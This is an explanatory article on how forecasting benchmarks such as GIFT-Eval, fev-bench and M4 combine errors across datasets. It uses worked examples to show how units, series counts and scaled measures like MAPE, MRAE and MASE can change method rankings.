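# Combining Errors Across Datasets in Forecasting Benchmarks: Scale, Averaging and Missing Results

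## What a forecasting benchmark measures and how it reaches one ranking

A forecasting benchmark is a fixed set of forecasting problems and a procedure for scoring methods on them. Researchers run every method on every problem, measure how far the forecasts are from the actual values, combine the errors into one figure per method, and rank the methods by that figure. Power companies, retailers and hospitals all use forecasts to plan, and testing dozens of methods on their own data is slow, so a ranking that holds across many kinds of data would save them a lot of work.

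Most current benchmarks exist to compare time series foundation models, which are neural networks trained once on a large, varied collection of series and then applied to new series without further training. Earlier methods must be fitted again for each new dataset. In *$t_0$*, a report on one foundation model, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) call GIFT-Eval and fev-bench the most widely adopted of these benchmarks. Researchers at Salesforce made GIFT-Eval, and a team at Amazon made fev-bench.

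### Series, tasks and test windows

A series is one sequence of measurements over time, such as the hourly load of one power grid. Its sampling frequency is how often a new measurement arrives, which in current benchmarks ranges from every ten seconds to once a year. A dataset is a collection of series from one source. The horizon is the number of future steps that a method must forecast, and one dataset at one sampling frequency and one horizon makes a task. (Some leaderboards use the word "configuration" for the same thing.)

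One dataset can supply many tasks. The Electricity dataset in GIFT-Eval holds 370 series, and the dataset list in Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, has it at four sampling frequencies. The 15-minute and hourly versions each have horizons of 48, 480 and 720 steps, the daily version has a horizon of 30 steps and the weekly version has one of 8, for a total of eight tasks. A horizon of 48 steps covers twelve hours in the 15-minute version and two days in the hourly one. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-EVAL*, count 23 datasets and 97 tasks in their benchmark, while Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, count 55 datasets in the same collection because they count each sampling frequency of a source separately.

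A test is fair only if the values to forecast played no part in building the method. Researchers therefore split each series at a cut-off, called the forecast origin. They give the method the values up to that point and compare its forecasts for the next steps with what happened. GIFT-Eval reserves the last tenth of each dataset for testing. A single storm or public holiday can decide the result at one cut-off, so both GIFT-Eval and fev-bench move the cut-off forward and repeat the test. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) calls this a rolling origin, as opposed to a fixed one. Each cut-off gives one test window. Datasets with fewer series get more windows in fev-bench: up to 20 for fewer than ten series, up to ten for 10 to 2,000, and one for more than 2,000.

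With foundation models, it is harder to check that the test data were kept out of training. Most benchmark data are public, and developers may have trained on some of them, so Shchur and colleagues have to rely on developers to report any overlap.

### From a single miss to a published score

Suppose a method forecasts a small grid's load over the next three hours as 52, 54 and 44 megawatts, and the load turns out to be 50, 60 and 40. The errors, actual minus forecast, are −2, +6 and −4. They add up to zero, which would make a mediocre forecast look perfect, so forecasters drop the signs. The absolute errors are then 2, 6 and 4, and their average, the mean absolute error or MAE, is 4 megawatts. In general, for a horizon of H steps with actual values y and forecasts ŷ,

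$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |y_h - \hat{y}_h|.$$

Whether an MAE of 4 megawatts is good depends on how hard the series is to forecast, so it needs to be compared with a baseline's error. The usual baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, gives the example of using last January's demand as the forecast for next January. For hourly load, the season is normally a day. If load in the same three hours yesterday was 45, 66 and 47 megawatts, the baseline's errors are 5, 6 and 7 megawatts, its MAE is 6, and the method's MAE is two thirds of that. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) uses a similar ratio but divides by the baseline's average error on the past of the series.

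Such baselines are harder to beat than they sound. The same chapter cites a 2014 study by Morlidge in which half of the forecasts at several businesses were no better than the plain naive forecast, which repeats the last value. Hewamalage and colleagues add that on a pure random walk, a series whose changes are all independent noise, a method can beat the plain naive forecast only by luck.

Many methods now forecast a probability distribution over future values instead of a single number. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends absolute error to these forecasts. It compares the whole distribution with the value that occurred, and it equals the absolute error when the distribution puts all its probability on a single value.

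The 4 megawatts above are an average over three steps of one window in one series. To get a published score, researchers average over the steps of the horizon, the test windows, the series in the dataset and, last, the datasets or tasks in the benchmark. Scoring forecast distributions adds another average, because benchmarks commonly approximate CRPS by scoring nine points of the distribution and averaging the results.

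In GIFT-Eval, the hourly Electricity task with the shortest horizon has 370 series, 20 windows and 48 steps, so a method's result on it combines 355,200 errors. The task on monthly births in the United States has one series, two windows and 12 steps, so a method's result on it combines only 24. Each task still gives one number per method, and the two numbers have the same weight in the final average.

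This equal weighting is a choice, and it affects the result. Suppose a method has an MAE of 10 on a dataset with one series, and an MAE of 2 on each of the nine series in another dataset, all in the same units. The average over the ten series is 2.8, while the average over the two datasets is 6. Both figures come from the same forecasts, but the second averages within each dataset first. Benchmarks differ in how many stages of averaging they use and what they group at each stage. *FETS Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of methods on energy data, summarises 17,010 experiments by dataset and target variable, by category of data, and overall.

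### The error table

Averaging the errors within each task produces a table with tasks as rows and methods as columns. The invented example below has four tasks and three methods, and each cell shows an MAE in the units of its row.

| Task | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid load, hourly, 24 steps (megawatts) | 410 | 380 | 395 |
| Shop sales, daily, 28 steps (items) | 2.1 | 2.4 | – |
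| River flow, monthly, 12 steps (cubic metres per second) | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| Hospital admissions, weekly, 8 steps (patients) | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Method A has the smallest error on two tasks, and B and C on one each. B beats A by 30 megawatts on grid load, and A beats B by 0.3 items on shop sales, but the table gives no way to compare megawatts with items. C has no result for shop sales, perhaps because the run took too long. The difficulty in benchmark rankings is turning a table like this into an order of methods. Real benchmark tables are larger. The one for fev-bench, with 100 tasks and 21 methods, has 2,100 cells.

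Even in a large benchmark, the ranking can depend on how errors are combined. *It's TIME* (2026) contains results for twelve foundation models on 50 datasets, and summarises the same forecasts both as an average error relative to the seasonal naive forecast and as an average rank among the twelve models. Under CRPS, Sundial has an average error of 0.663, Moirai 0.666 and VisionTS++ 0.671, where lower is better. By average rank, the order of these three is reversed, with VisionTS++ at 8.21, Moirai at 8.74 and Sundial at 9.41.

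One problem is that the rows differ in scale. MAE is scale-dependent, so its value changes with the units of the data. In kilowatts, the first row above would be 410,000, 380,000 and 395,000, but the accuracy of all three methods would be unchanged.

GIFT-Eval's tasks and series are also spread unevenly over the sampling frequencies. It has 24,000 quarterly series, all in one task, and 22 series measured every ten seconds, which fill six tasks because they come from two datasets with three horizons each. Quarterly data would therefore have about 17 percent of the weight in an average over series and 1 percent in an average over tasks, while ten-second data would have about 0.02 percent and 6 percent. Neither weighting is clearly right. Shchur and colleagues leave out anything more frequent than once a minute, reasoning that people who work with such data mostly want to detect anomalies or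 classify signals. They also don't repeat a dataset at several horizons, because the resulting tasks are correlated and add little. Those decisions are defensible, but a team with other customers in mind could reasonably make different ones.

A benchmark's results table can also have missing entries. In the fev-bench runs, some statistical methods took longer than the six hours allowed for a task, one foundation model ran out of memory, and one neural network's training failed numerically. Other entries contain a number that shouldn't be trusted because the developer trained the model on that dataset. Results can also be missing because a model was added later than others. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that admits models at different dates, gives a model added later no official rank until it has enough test results in common with the models already there.

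Developers cite their models' places on a leaderboard, the public table that ranks every submitted method, as evidence of accuracy. Salesforce, the company behind GIFT-Eval, announced that its own model, Moirai 2.0, ranked first on that benchmark's leaderboard by MASE among models with no leakage of test data. IBM Research has claimed first place on the same leaderboard for several of its models, each in a category with its own conditions. It says FlowState-r1.1 leads in single-number forecasts among models that are zero-shot, replicable and free of leakage, and PatchTST-FM-r1 leads in probabilistic forecasts among those that are replicable, non-agentic and free of leakage.

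Users also choose models by their rankings. Laglil and colleagues, a university group in Grenoble working with the firm Savoye, wanted strong pretrained models to adapt to specific datasets. They considered only the top five models on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard as of 9 April 2026, so they ruled out lower-ranked models without trying them. Of the five, they kept the two that were open to fine-tuning and had no test leakage.

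In the comparison that Meyer and colleagues published in September 2026, the models ranked third to sixth on GIFT-Eval are within 1 percent of one another on CRPS. The paper points out that the ranks alone don't show how close these models are. With gaps this small, a slight change in the averaging could reorder them. Hewamalage and colleagues argue more broadly that careless evaluation has filled the machine-learning literature on forecasting with spurious results and slowed the field down.

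The choice of rule can therefore affect the ranking. Three kinds of evidence help show how much it matters in practice. Researchers have rescored the same forecasts under different rules, and they have ranked the same methods on different selections of datasets. Public leaderboards also record which methods came first over several years, and by what measure.

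## Why an average of raw errors follows the dataset with the largest numbers

The simplest way to rank methods from a table of errors is to average each method's column and put the lowest average first. The invented table below gives the test MAE of the seasonal naive forecast and two other methods, A and B, on four datasets with one task each. A and B are unrelated to the methods in the earlier table.

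| Dataset | Seasonal naive | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity load (megawatts) | 1000 | 700 | 800 |
| Retail sales (items) | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Temperature (degrees) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Unemployment rate (percentage points) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Average | 253.1 | 178.4 | 202.2 |

A has the lower average raw error, 178.4 against 202.2 for B. But B has the smaller error on three of the four datasets, and A does worse than the seasonal naive forecast on those three.

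Now suppose the forecasts are the same but the grid operator had recorded its load in gigawatts. The electricity row becomes 1.0, 0.7 and 0.8, and the other rows stay the same. The averages are then 3.38 for the seasonal naive forecast, 3.61 for A and 2.43 for B, so B comes first and A does worse than even the seasonal naive forecast.

The size of the gaps explains the reversal. A beats B by 100 megawatts on electricity, while B beats A by 4 items, 0.7 degrees and 0.15 percentage points on the other datasets. Those three gaps add up to 4.85, a sum with no meaningful unit. A is ahead on average when load is in megawatts, because its gap of 100 is larger than 4.85, but the same gap is only 0.1 in gigawatts, which puts B ahead. A stays ahead for any unit of load smaller than about 20.6 megawatts, and B is ahead for any larger one.

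### The weights hidden in the average

A little algebra gives the exact influence of each dataset. Write $E_r$ for a method's MAE on dataset $r$ and $B_r$ for the seasonal naive's MAE on the same dataset. The error ratio $E_r/B_r$ compares the two without any units, and a ratio below 1 means that the method beats the baseline. Dividing the method's average error by the baseline's average error gives

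$$\frac{\sum_r E_r}{\sum_r B_r}=\sum_r w_r\,\frac{E_r}{B_r},\qquad w_r=\frac{B_r}{\sum_s B_s}.$$

The number of datasets cancels on the left, and multiplying and dividing each $E_r$ by $B_r$ gives the right-hand side. The weights $w_r$ add up to one. Every method is divided by the same baseline average, so the order doesn't change. Ranking methods by average raw error is therefore the same as ranking them by a weighted average of their error ratios, with weights proportional to the baseline's error on each dataset.

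| Dataset | A's error ratio | B's error ratio | Weight, load in megawatts | Weight, load in gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity load | 0.70 | 0.80 | 98.8% | 7.4% |
| Retail sales | 1.10 | 0.70 | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| Temperature | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.2% | 14.8% |
| Unemployment rate | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.05% | 3.7% |
| Weighted average for A | | | 0.705 | 1.070 |
| Weighted average for B | | | 0.799 | 0.719 |

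When load is measured in megawatts, electricity accounts for 98.8 percent of the weight. For a method that matches the baseline on every dataset, forecasting retail sales perfectly would lower total error by 10, the same as cutting its electricity error by 1 percent. Switching to gigawatts doesn't fix the problem, because retail sales then account for 74 percent of the weight. B ranks first in that version, as it should on most reasonable views, but it does so because the retail figures are now the largest in the table.

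Weights this uneven also waste most of the data. Statisticians often measure the loss with an effective number, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. Four equally weighted datasets have an effective number of 4. Here it is 1.03 in megawatts and 1.7 in gigawatts, so adding three small datasets to an electricity load benchmark provides almost no extra evidence.

The choice of baseline affects the weights but not the raw average, which is computed without one. With method B as the baseline instead of the seasonal naive, electricity would have 98.9 percent of the weight.

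Even among datasets in the same unit, some have larger baseline errors because they are harder to forecast. Suppose two warehouses each ship about 1,000 items a day, and the seasonal naive forecast misses by 50 items at the steady one and by 200 at the erratic one. A plain average gives the erratic warehouse 80 percent of the weight. Errors also usually grow with the forecast horizon, so the later steps of a long forecast can outweigh the early ones. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that this is especially marked for cumulative counts of cases or deaths, where errors build up over time, and they suggest looking at each horizon separately.

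The same algebra applies to the mean squared error, but the weights are proportional to the baseline's squared error, which makes the imbalance much worse. If the four baseline figures above were root mean squared errors (RMSE), electricity measured in megawatts would hold 99.99 percent of the weight. Switching electricity to gigawatts would give retail sales 95 percent. Changing a dataset's unit by a factor of 1,000 changes its relative weight by a factor of a million.

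Forecasting researchers ran into this problem in the 1980s. The M-competition of 1982 compared methods on 1,001 demographic, industrial and economic series, and Arnold Zellner later argued that a Bayesian method had been the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recount in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* that Chris Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that five series dominated the RMSE ranking, while the other 996 had little effect on it. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) also attributed good performance on squared error in that competition solely to a small number of series and to the effects of scale. In a 1982 survey of 145 forecasting experts, practitioners picked RMSE more often than any other measure for comparing methods across series, and academics favoured it even more strongly.

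If a few series decide a ranking, a different sample of series should produce a different ranking. Armstrong and Collopy tested this on annual and quarterly series from the M-competition. They split the annual series into five groups of 18, ranked 11 methods within each group, and measured how well the rankings agreed. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They did the same with 13 methods on five groups of quarterly series. Averaged over short and long horizons, the correlation was 0.20 for RMSE, and for forecasts eight quarters ahead it was −0.13. The most stable measure was the share of forecasts on which a method beat a random walk, with a correlation of 0.70. They calculated that RMSE would need 170 annual series to rank methods as reliably as that measure did with 18. Scale is probably not the only reason RMSE rankings were unstable,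 because squaring also magnifies single large errors within a series. The study did not include plain MAE, which could have separated the two effects.

### Pooling the series within one dataset

Benchmark designers know about the problem of units, and they rarely average raw errors across datasets. Many of them use a pooled measure that removes the dataset's unit. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) adds up the absolute errors over all series and all steps and divides by the sum of the actual values:

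$$\text{WAPE}=\frac{\sum_{i,t}|y_{i,t}-\hat y_{i,t}|}{\sum_{i,t}|y_{i,t}|},$$

where $i$ runs over the series and $t$ over the forecast steps. (Hewamalage and colleagues call this version the normalised deviation, and keep the name WAPE for the same ratio computed on one series.) Converting the whole dataset from megawatts to gigawatts divides the top and the bottom by 1,000, so the score stays the same.

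But dividing all of a dataset's errors by one number doesn't change how much each series counts relative to the others. The pooled score is a weighted average of the percentage errors of the individual series, each weighted by its share of the total volume. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 bottles of water and 10 candles a day. One method misses by 80 bottles and 8 candles on average, and another by 90 bottles and 2 candles. The first has a WAPE of 88/1,010, or 8.7 percent, and the second has 92/1,010, or 9.1 percent. The first method scores better even though its error on candles is 80 percent and the second's is only 20 percent, because water has 99 percent of the volume and therefore 99 percent of the weight.

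Forecasts of a distribution have a counterpart in the weighted quantile loss. It starts from the quantile loss, which scores one point of the forecast distribution at a time. For the quantile at level $q$, the loss is

$$\rho_q=\begin{cases}2q\,|y-\hat y| & \text{if the forecast is too low,}\\ 2(1-q)\,|y-\hat y| & \text{if it is too high.}\end{cases}$$

At the median, where $q$ is 0.5, this loss equals the absolute error. At the 90th percentile, a forecast that is too low has nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. If sales are 100, a 90th percentile forecast of 80 has a loss of 36 and one of 120 has a loss of 4. The weighted quantile loss averages these losses over the quantile levels, sums them over all series and steps, and divides by the total of the actual values, just as WAPE divides the total absolute error.

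Pooling errors across the series in a task is the more common way to score forecast distributions in benchmarks, according to Shchur and colleagues, who give GIFT-Eval as one example. For fev-bench, they instead divide each series' loss by that series' own past seasonal error, and they report the pooled measures only in a supplement. A benchmark that pools within tasks and then averages over tasks gives each task equal weight, but within a task the series with the largest values mostly determine the score. If a few of the 370 series in the Electricity dataset are hundreds of times larger than the rest, a method's score on all eight Electricity tasks depends mostly on those few.

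Hewamalage and colleagues consider a single divisor per dataset suitable when its series have similar scales, because it then makes scores comparable across datasets without favouring any series much. A single divisor is hardest to defend when one dataset mixes different quantities. Suppose a weather dataset contains air pressure in pascals, around 100,000, and wind speed in metres per second, around 5. The pooled score would mostly reflect errors in air pressure, and recording pressure in hectopascals would change it.

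### Weighting by the number of series

Even when errors have no units, the number of series is a second source of unintended weight. The standard example is the M4 competition of 2018, which contained 100,000 series at six sampling frequencies and scored methods with two unit-free measures, MASE and a percentage error. The University of Nicosia, which organised it, published the number of series at each frequency, and *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) lists the horizons. Multiplying the number of series by the horizon gives the number of values each method had to forecast at each frequency.

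| Frequency | Series | Share of series | Horizon | Share of forecast values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 23.0% | 6 | 10.8% |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 24.0% | 8 | 15.0% |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 48.0% | 18 | 67.6% |
| Weekly | 359 | 0.4% | 13 | 0.4% |
| Daily | 4,227 | 4.2% | 14 | 4.6% |
| Hourly | 414 | 0.4% | 48 | 1.6% |

Yearly, quarterly and monthly data make up 95 percent of the series. Hourly data get 0.4 percent of the weight in an average over series and 1.6 percent in an average over all forecast values, so a method could fail on every hourly series with little effect on either average.

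Castle and colleagues report a case close to this. After entering a method called Card in the competition, they built a much simpler one, THIMA.log, to understand why simple trend methods do well. The two tie at 0.865 on the official summary measure, which weights the frequencies by their number of series. On hourly data, THIMA.log's errors are about three times as large as Card's, with a MASE of 2.50 against 0.80. THIMA.log makes up the difference on yearly data, where its MASE is 3.05 against Card's 3.26. The yearly gap is only 0.21, but it covers 23,000 series, so it moves the average nearly seven times as much as the hourly gap of 1.70.

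Based on their figures, THIMA.log has a slightly lower average MASE than Card when the average is weighted by the number of series (about 1.60 against 1.62). When the six frequencies are weighted equally, Card has the lower average (1.96 against 2.25).

Mallona (2026), in *M4 forecasting competition*, ranked the top 25 methods again with equal weight for each frequency. Pawlikowski's method came first, and Slawek Smyl's, the official winner, came third. Dropping the hourly data from this ranking shifted one method by 13 places, more than dropping any other frequency did. The new weights may not explain all of the difference from the official ranking, because Mallona also combined the two error measures differently.

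Giving each frequency equal weight isn't neutral either. It makes one hourly series count as much as 116 monthly ones, and it bases a sixth of the final score on only 414 hourly series. All 414 are in the category that the organisers labelled "Other", so they represent none of the competition's named fields, such as finance or industry. Counting every series equally makes sense if the collection resembles the series that a user has to forecast. Someone with only hourly data would do better to use the hourly results than either average.

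The number of series in each collection can also determine which collection dominates an average. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) tests on M4 together with 1,001 series from the first M-competition, 2,829 from the third and 1,311 on tourism. M4 would make up 95 percent of an average over all of those series. The study notes that few methods beat the naive forecast on the yearly tourism data, but those 518 series would make up half a percent of the average. Averaging over observations instead of series shifts the weight towards datasets with long series. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) observe in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* that the classic collections have many short series, while the datasets used to test recent neural networks have a few very long ones.

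When an analyst averages raw errors over series, a dataset's weight is its number of series times the baseline's average error on them. Suppose the four-dataset example has one national load series, 30,000 retail products, 20 weather stations and 50 regional unemployment rates. Retail sales then get 99.6 percent of the weight, even with load in megawatts. The average error is 11.0 for A and 7.0 for B, so B wins without any change of unit.

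### When large series should count more

Sometimes a user wants large series to dominate. Suppose a company loses 40 euros for every megawatt of error in its load forecast and 5 euros for every item of error in its retail sales forecast. With one series of each, A's errors cost it 28,055 euros and B's cost it 32,035, so A is the better method for this company, even though B is better on retail sales. The two other datasets get no weight because the company loses no money on them. Unlike a raw average, this comparison doesn't depend on the units. In gigawatts, A's electricity error is 0.7, but the loss is 40,000 euros per gigawatt, so the cost is still 28,000 euros.

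Armstrong and Collopy make the same point about stock control, where losses depend on the money tied up in extra stock or lost in missed sales, and a percentage error has no obvious link to either. Under a relative measure, cutting the error from 40 to 20 counts the same as cutting it from 10 to 5, but the effects on costs are seldom equal. They conclude that RMSE, despite its faults, is more useful to a decision maker than the unit-free measures. They still advise against using it to compare methods across series, because its rankings were so unstable that they were a poor guide to which method would do best on other data.

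Hewamalage and colleagues accept that accuracy on the largest series can be a valid goal in retail. They add that the errors should then be in the unit that matters to the business, which may be the value of sales rather than the number of items. Converting all the sales to another currency changes every method's error by the same factor, so the ranking of methods stays the same, but converting only some of the series can change it.

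Epidemiologists have defended scale weighting on different grounds. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalisations for the United States and each state, and scored them by absolute error and by the weighted interval score, which approximates CRPS for forecasts given as a set of intervals. Bracher and colleagues acknowledge that large states and weeks of high activity dominate the average of either score, but argue that this is right. A forecast of 200 deaths when 400 people die should be penalised more than a forecast of 2 deaths when 4 die, whereas the percentage error would be 50 percent in both cases.

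This argument is convincing for a national agency that has to decide where to send help. It is weaker for a small state's health department, which wants to know which model works there but gets an answer that depends mainly on California and Texas. Other epidemiologists have proposed scoring the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, which removes much of the emphasis on large outbreaks. The two positions differ on how much a death in one place should count relative to a death in another, and both can be argued because every error is in the same unit. Nobody could make a comparable argument for counting an error of one megawatt as equal to an error of one degree.

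Deliberate weights applied to raw errors multiply the hidden weights and don't replace them. A Walmart sales competition gave holiday weeks five times the weight of other weeks, and Hewamalage and colleagues caution that under such a scheme, series with large sales still count for more than small ones. In the four-dataset example, an organiser who considered retail sales twice as important as anything else, and doubled their weight, would raise their share only from 1.0 to 2.0 percent. The weights have the intended effect only if the organiser first removes the scale from each error, as the M5 competition did before weighting products by their sales revenue.

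## Scaled error measures and where each one fails

An analyst can remove the unit from an error in megawatts by dividing it by another quantity in megawatts, such as the actual load or the error of a baseline forecast. Forecasters have tried several versions of both, and each fails on some kind of series, usually because the divisor comes close to zero.

### Percentage errors

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the actual value at that step:

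$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_h-\hat y_h|}{|y_h|}.$$

The small grid in the opening example had loads of 50, 60 and 40 megawatts, and the forecasts missed by 2, 6 and 4. The percentage errors are 4, 10 and 10 percent, and their mean, the MAPE, is 8 percent. MAPE is popular partly because it is easy to understand. It was the main measure in the M-competition of 1982, and most textbooks still recommended it when Hyndman and Koehler (2006) wrote *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. Synthefy's *MUSEval Leaderboard* is a public ranking of methods that forecast several related series together, and it lists the method with the lowest MAPE first.

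If an outage in a fourth hour cuts the load to 0.5 megawatts while the method forecasts 2.5, the miss is 2 megawatts, as in the first hour, but it counts as 400 percent and raises the MAPE from 8 percent to 106. With a load of exactly zero, the MAPE would be undefined. Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013) note in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* that many commercial packages skip periods with zero demand and report a MAPE anyway. Hewamalage and colleagues object that this treats accuracy in those periods as unimportant.

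Percentage errors also need a scale with a meaningful zero. If the forecast is 12 degrees Celsius and the day reaches 10, the error is 20 percent. In Fahrenheit, the same forecast is 53.6 and the actual temperature is 50, so the error is 7.2 percent.

MAPE also favours low forecasts. Suppose a shop's daily sales of an item are equally likely to be 2, 3, 5, 6 or 14. A forecast of 5, the median, has an expected MAPE of 60 percent. A forecast of 3 has an expected MAPE of 44 percent, although sales exceed 3 on three days out of five. When neither sales nor forecasts can be negative, a forecast that is too low has an error of at most 100 percent, while the error of one that is too high has no upper limit. Forecasting 2 on a day with sales of 14 gives an error of 86 percent, and forecasting 14 on a day with sales of 2 gives an error of 600 percent.

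*Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation*, a 2016 article in *Operations Research*, works out the best forecast under two large families of unit-free measures and finds that they can favor pessimistic or optimistic forecasts. In its example, which combines financial analysts' forecasts of stock prices, methods that always give an estimate below the analysts' mean or median generally score better on percentage errors. Methods that give a higher estimate do better on measures based on what the article calls relative error. Forecasters use "relative error" for several things, so the second finding shouldn't be applied to errors divided by a baseline's error.

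The symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, was meant to treat actual values and forecasts alike. It divides by the average of the two:

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{200\,|y_h-\hat y_h|}{|y_h|+|\hat y_h|}.$$

sMAPE stays the same if the forecast and the actual value are swapped, but misses of equal size above and below the same actual value get different scores. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 50 scores 67 and a forecast of 150 scores 40, because the higher forecast makes the divisor larger. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that sMAPE may therefore favour methods that forecast slightly too high.

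The upper limit of 200 on sMAPE stops a single step from dominating the average, but when actual sales are zero, a forecast of 0.01 items and one of 1,000 items both score 200. Suilin's 2017 version sets a fixed minimum for the divisor. A minimum of about half a unit may suit a product that sells in the hundreds, but it would apply across most of the range of a series that runs from 0 to 1.

### Dividing by the baseline's error at the same step

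Another approach compares the method with a baseline at every step. The mean relative absolute error (MRAE) divides each miss by the baseline's miss at that step and averages the results:

$$\text{MRAE}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_h-\hat y_h|}{|y_h-b_h|},$$

where $b_h$ is the baseline's forecast. In the grid example the seasonal naive missed by 5, 6 and 7 megawatts, so the ratios are 0.4, 1.0 and 0.57, and the MRAE is 0.66. Suppose yesterday's load in the first hour had been 49.9 megawatts instead of 45. The baseline would then have missed by only 0.1, the first ratio would be 20, and the MRAE would be 7.2. The method's forecasts are the same in both cases. If yesterday's load had been exactly 50, the MRAE would be infinite.

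In an example from Hewamalage and colleagues, a model's MAE is slightly worse in the first of two scenarios, at 0.41, but its MRAE, which divides the model's errors by a naive baseline's, is 0.25 there and 4.46 in the second. This happens because the baseline did badly in the first scenario. Hyndman and Koehler describe a more general problem, which is that the distribution of such ratios has an undefined mean and an infinite variance, so averaging more of them doesn't bring the result closer to a stable value.

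Armstrong and Collopy kept the comparison with a baseline but recommended trimming extreme ratios and using the median or the geometric mean. Trimming requires choosing a cut-off. The geometric mean multiplies the ratios, so a single perfect forecast makes the score zero, however bad the others are.

Averaging the errors before dividing is safer. With the lucky first hour included, the baseline's MAE over the three hours is 4.37 megawatts and the method's is 4, so the ratio is 0.92. This relative MAE breaks down only when the baseline is right, or almost right, at every step of the test window, which is unusual over a long window but common over a short one. For a single step, the relative MAE equals the per-step ratio it was meant to replace.

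### Scaling by past errors

Hyndman and Koehler's answer was to take the divisor from the past of the series. In its seasonal form, the mean absolute scaled error is

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|,\qquad a=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|.$$

Here $T$ is the number of past values and $m$ is the seasonal period, the number of steps in one season. The divisor $a$ is the average error that the seasonal naive forecast would have made on the past values. A made-up quarterly series shows the calculation.

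| Quarter | Two years ago | Last year | This year | Method's forecast | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 23 | 22 |
| 2 | 30 | 33 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
| 3 | 40 | 41 | 44 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | 30 | 32 | 39 | 33 | 32 |

The quarters changed by 2, 3, 1 and 2 between the two past years, so the average change $a$ is 2. The method missed this year's values by 1, 2, 3 and 6, an average of 3, so its MASE is 3/2 = 1.5.

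Dividing by the baseline's error on past data has several advantages. The history is usually much longer than the test window, so one unusually accurate baseline forecast is averaged with many ordinary ones. The same divisor applies to every step, so even a single forecast can be scored. The divisor is also fixed before the test begins, so an odd event in the test window can't change it. Zeros in the test window and steady trends don't cause problems either.

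Comparing a method's MASE with 1 doesn't always show whether it beat the baseline, although many papers, including *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), interpret a MASE below 1 as beating it and one above 1 as losing to it. In the table, the seasonal naive forecast missed this year's values by 2, 2, 3 and 7, an average of 3.5, so its own MASE is 1.75. The method's MASE is 1.5, which is above 1 but still better than the baseline's. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) explains that the seasonal naive's MASE doesn't have to equal 1 because it compares the forecast's errors in the test period with its errors in the past.

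The gap is larger when the divisor uses one-step changes, as Hyndman and Koehler first proposed. On a random walk, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps ahead, so the best possible forecast over 18 steps has an expected MASE of about 2.9. *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026), which uses a one-step divisor, warns that scores above 1 are usual even for strong models. Hewamalage and colleagues add that these scores cannot be compared between datasets with different horizons. Computing the baseline's past errors over the same horizon as the test fixes this, but it takes more work and is harder to explain.

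A change in the behaviour of a series also distorts the score. If a calm series becomes erratic as the test period starts, every method has a high MASE, including those that beat the baseline in that period. Two products with the same sales and forecasts in the test period can have different scores because their sales differed years earlier. Prestwich and colleagues mention this as a reason MASE can be hard to interpret.

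The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) replaces absolute errors with squared ones:

$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}(y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h})^2}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-m})^2}}.$$

For the quarterly series, the mean squared error is 12.5 and the mean squared past change is 4.5, so the RMSSE is √(12.5 / 4.5) = 1.67. Squaring makes the divisor sensitive to outliers. If 98 of 100 past changes had a size of 1 and a one-day spike caused the other two, each of size 100, the mean absolute change would be 2.98 and the root mean squared change would be 14.2. A forecast that is always off by 3 would then have a MASE of 1.0 but an RMSSE of 0.21, so an old spike can give a mediocre forecast an excellent RMSSE.

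Shchur and colleagues score forecast distributions in fev-bench with the scaled quantile loss, which has the same divisor and the same weak point as MASE.

### When the history is nearly flat

On a single series, both methods' errors have the same divisor, so scaling can't change their order. Averaging over series can change it, because one series with a very small divisor can outweigh the rest. Suppose method P has a MASE of 0.8 and method Q a MASE of 0.9 on 99 series out of 100. On the last series, the average past change, which is the divisor, was only 0.01. In the test period P misses that series by 2 units and Q by 1.5, so they score 200 and 150.

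| | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| MASE on each of 99 series | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| MASE on the flat series | 200 | 150 |
| Mean over 100 series | 2.79 | 2.39 |

Q ranks first, although P is better on 99 series. P's advantage on those series totals 9.9, so P loses if it trails by more than 9.9 on the last one. If the past changes in the last series had averaged 0.1 instead of 0.01, P would score 20 on it and Q 15, and P would win with an average score of 0.99 against Q's 1.04.

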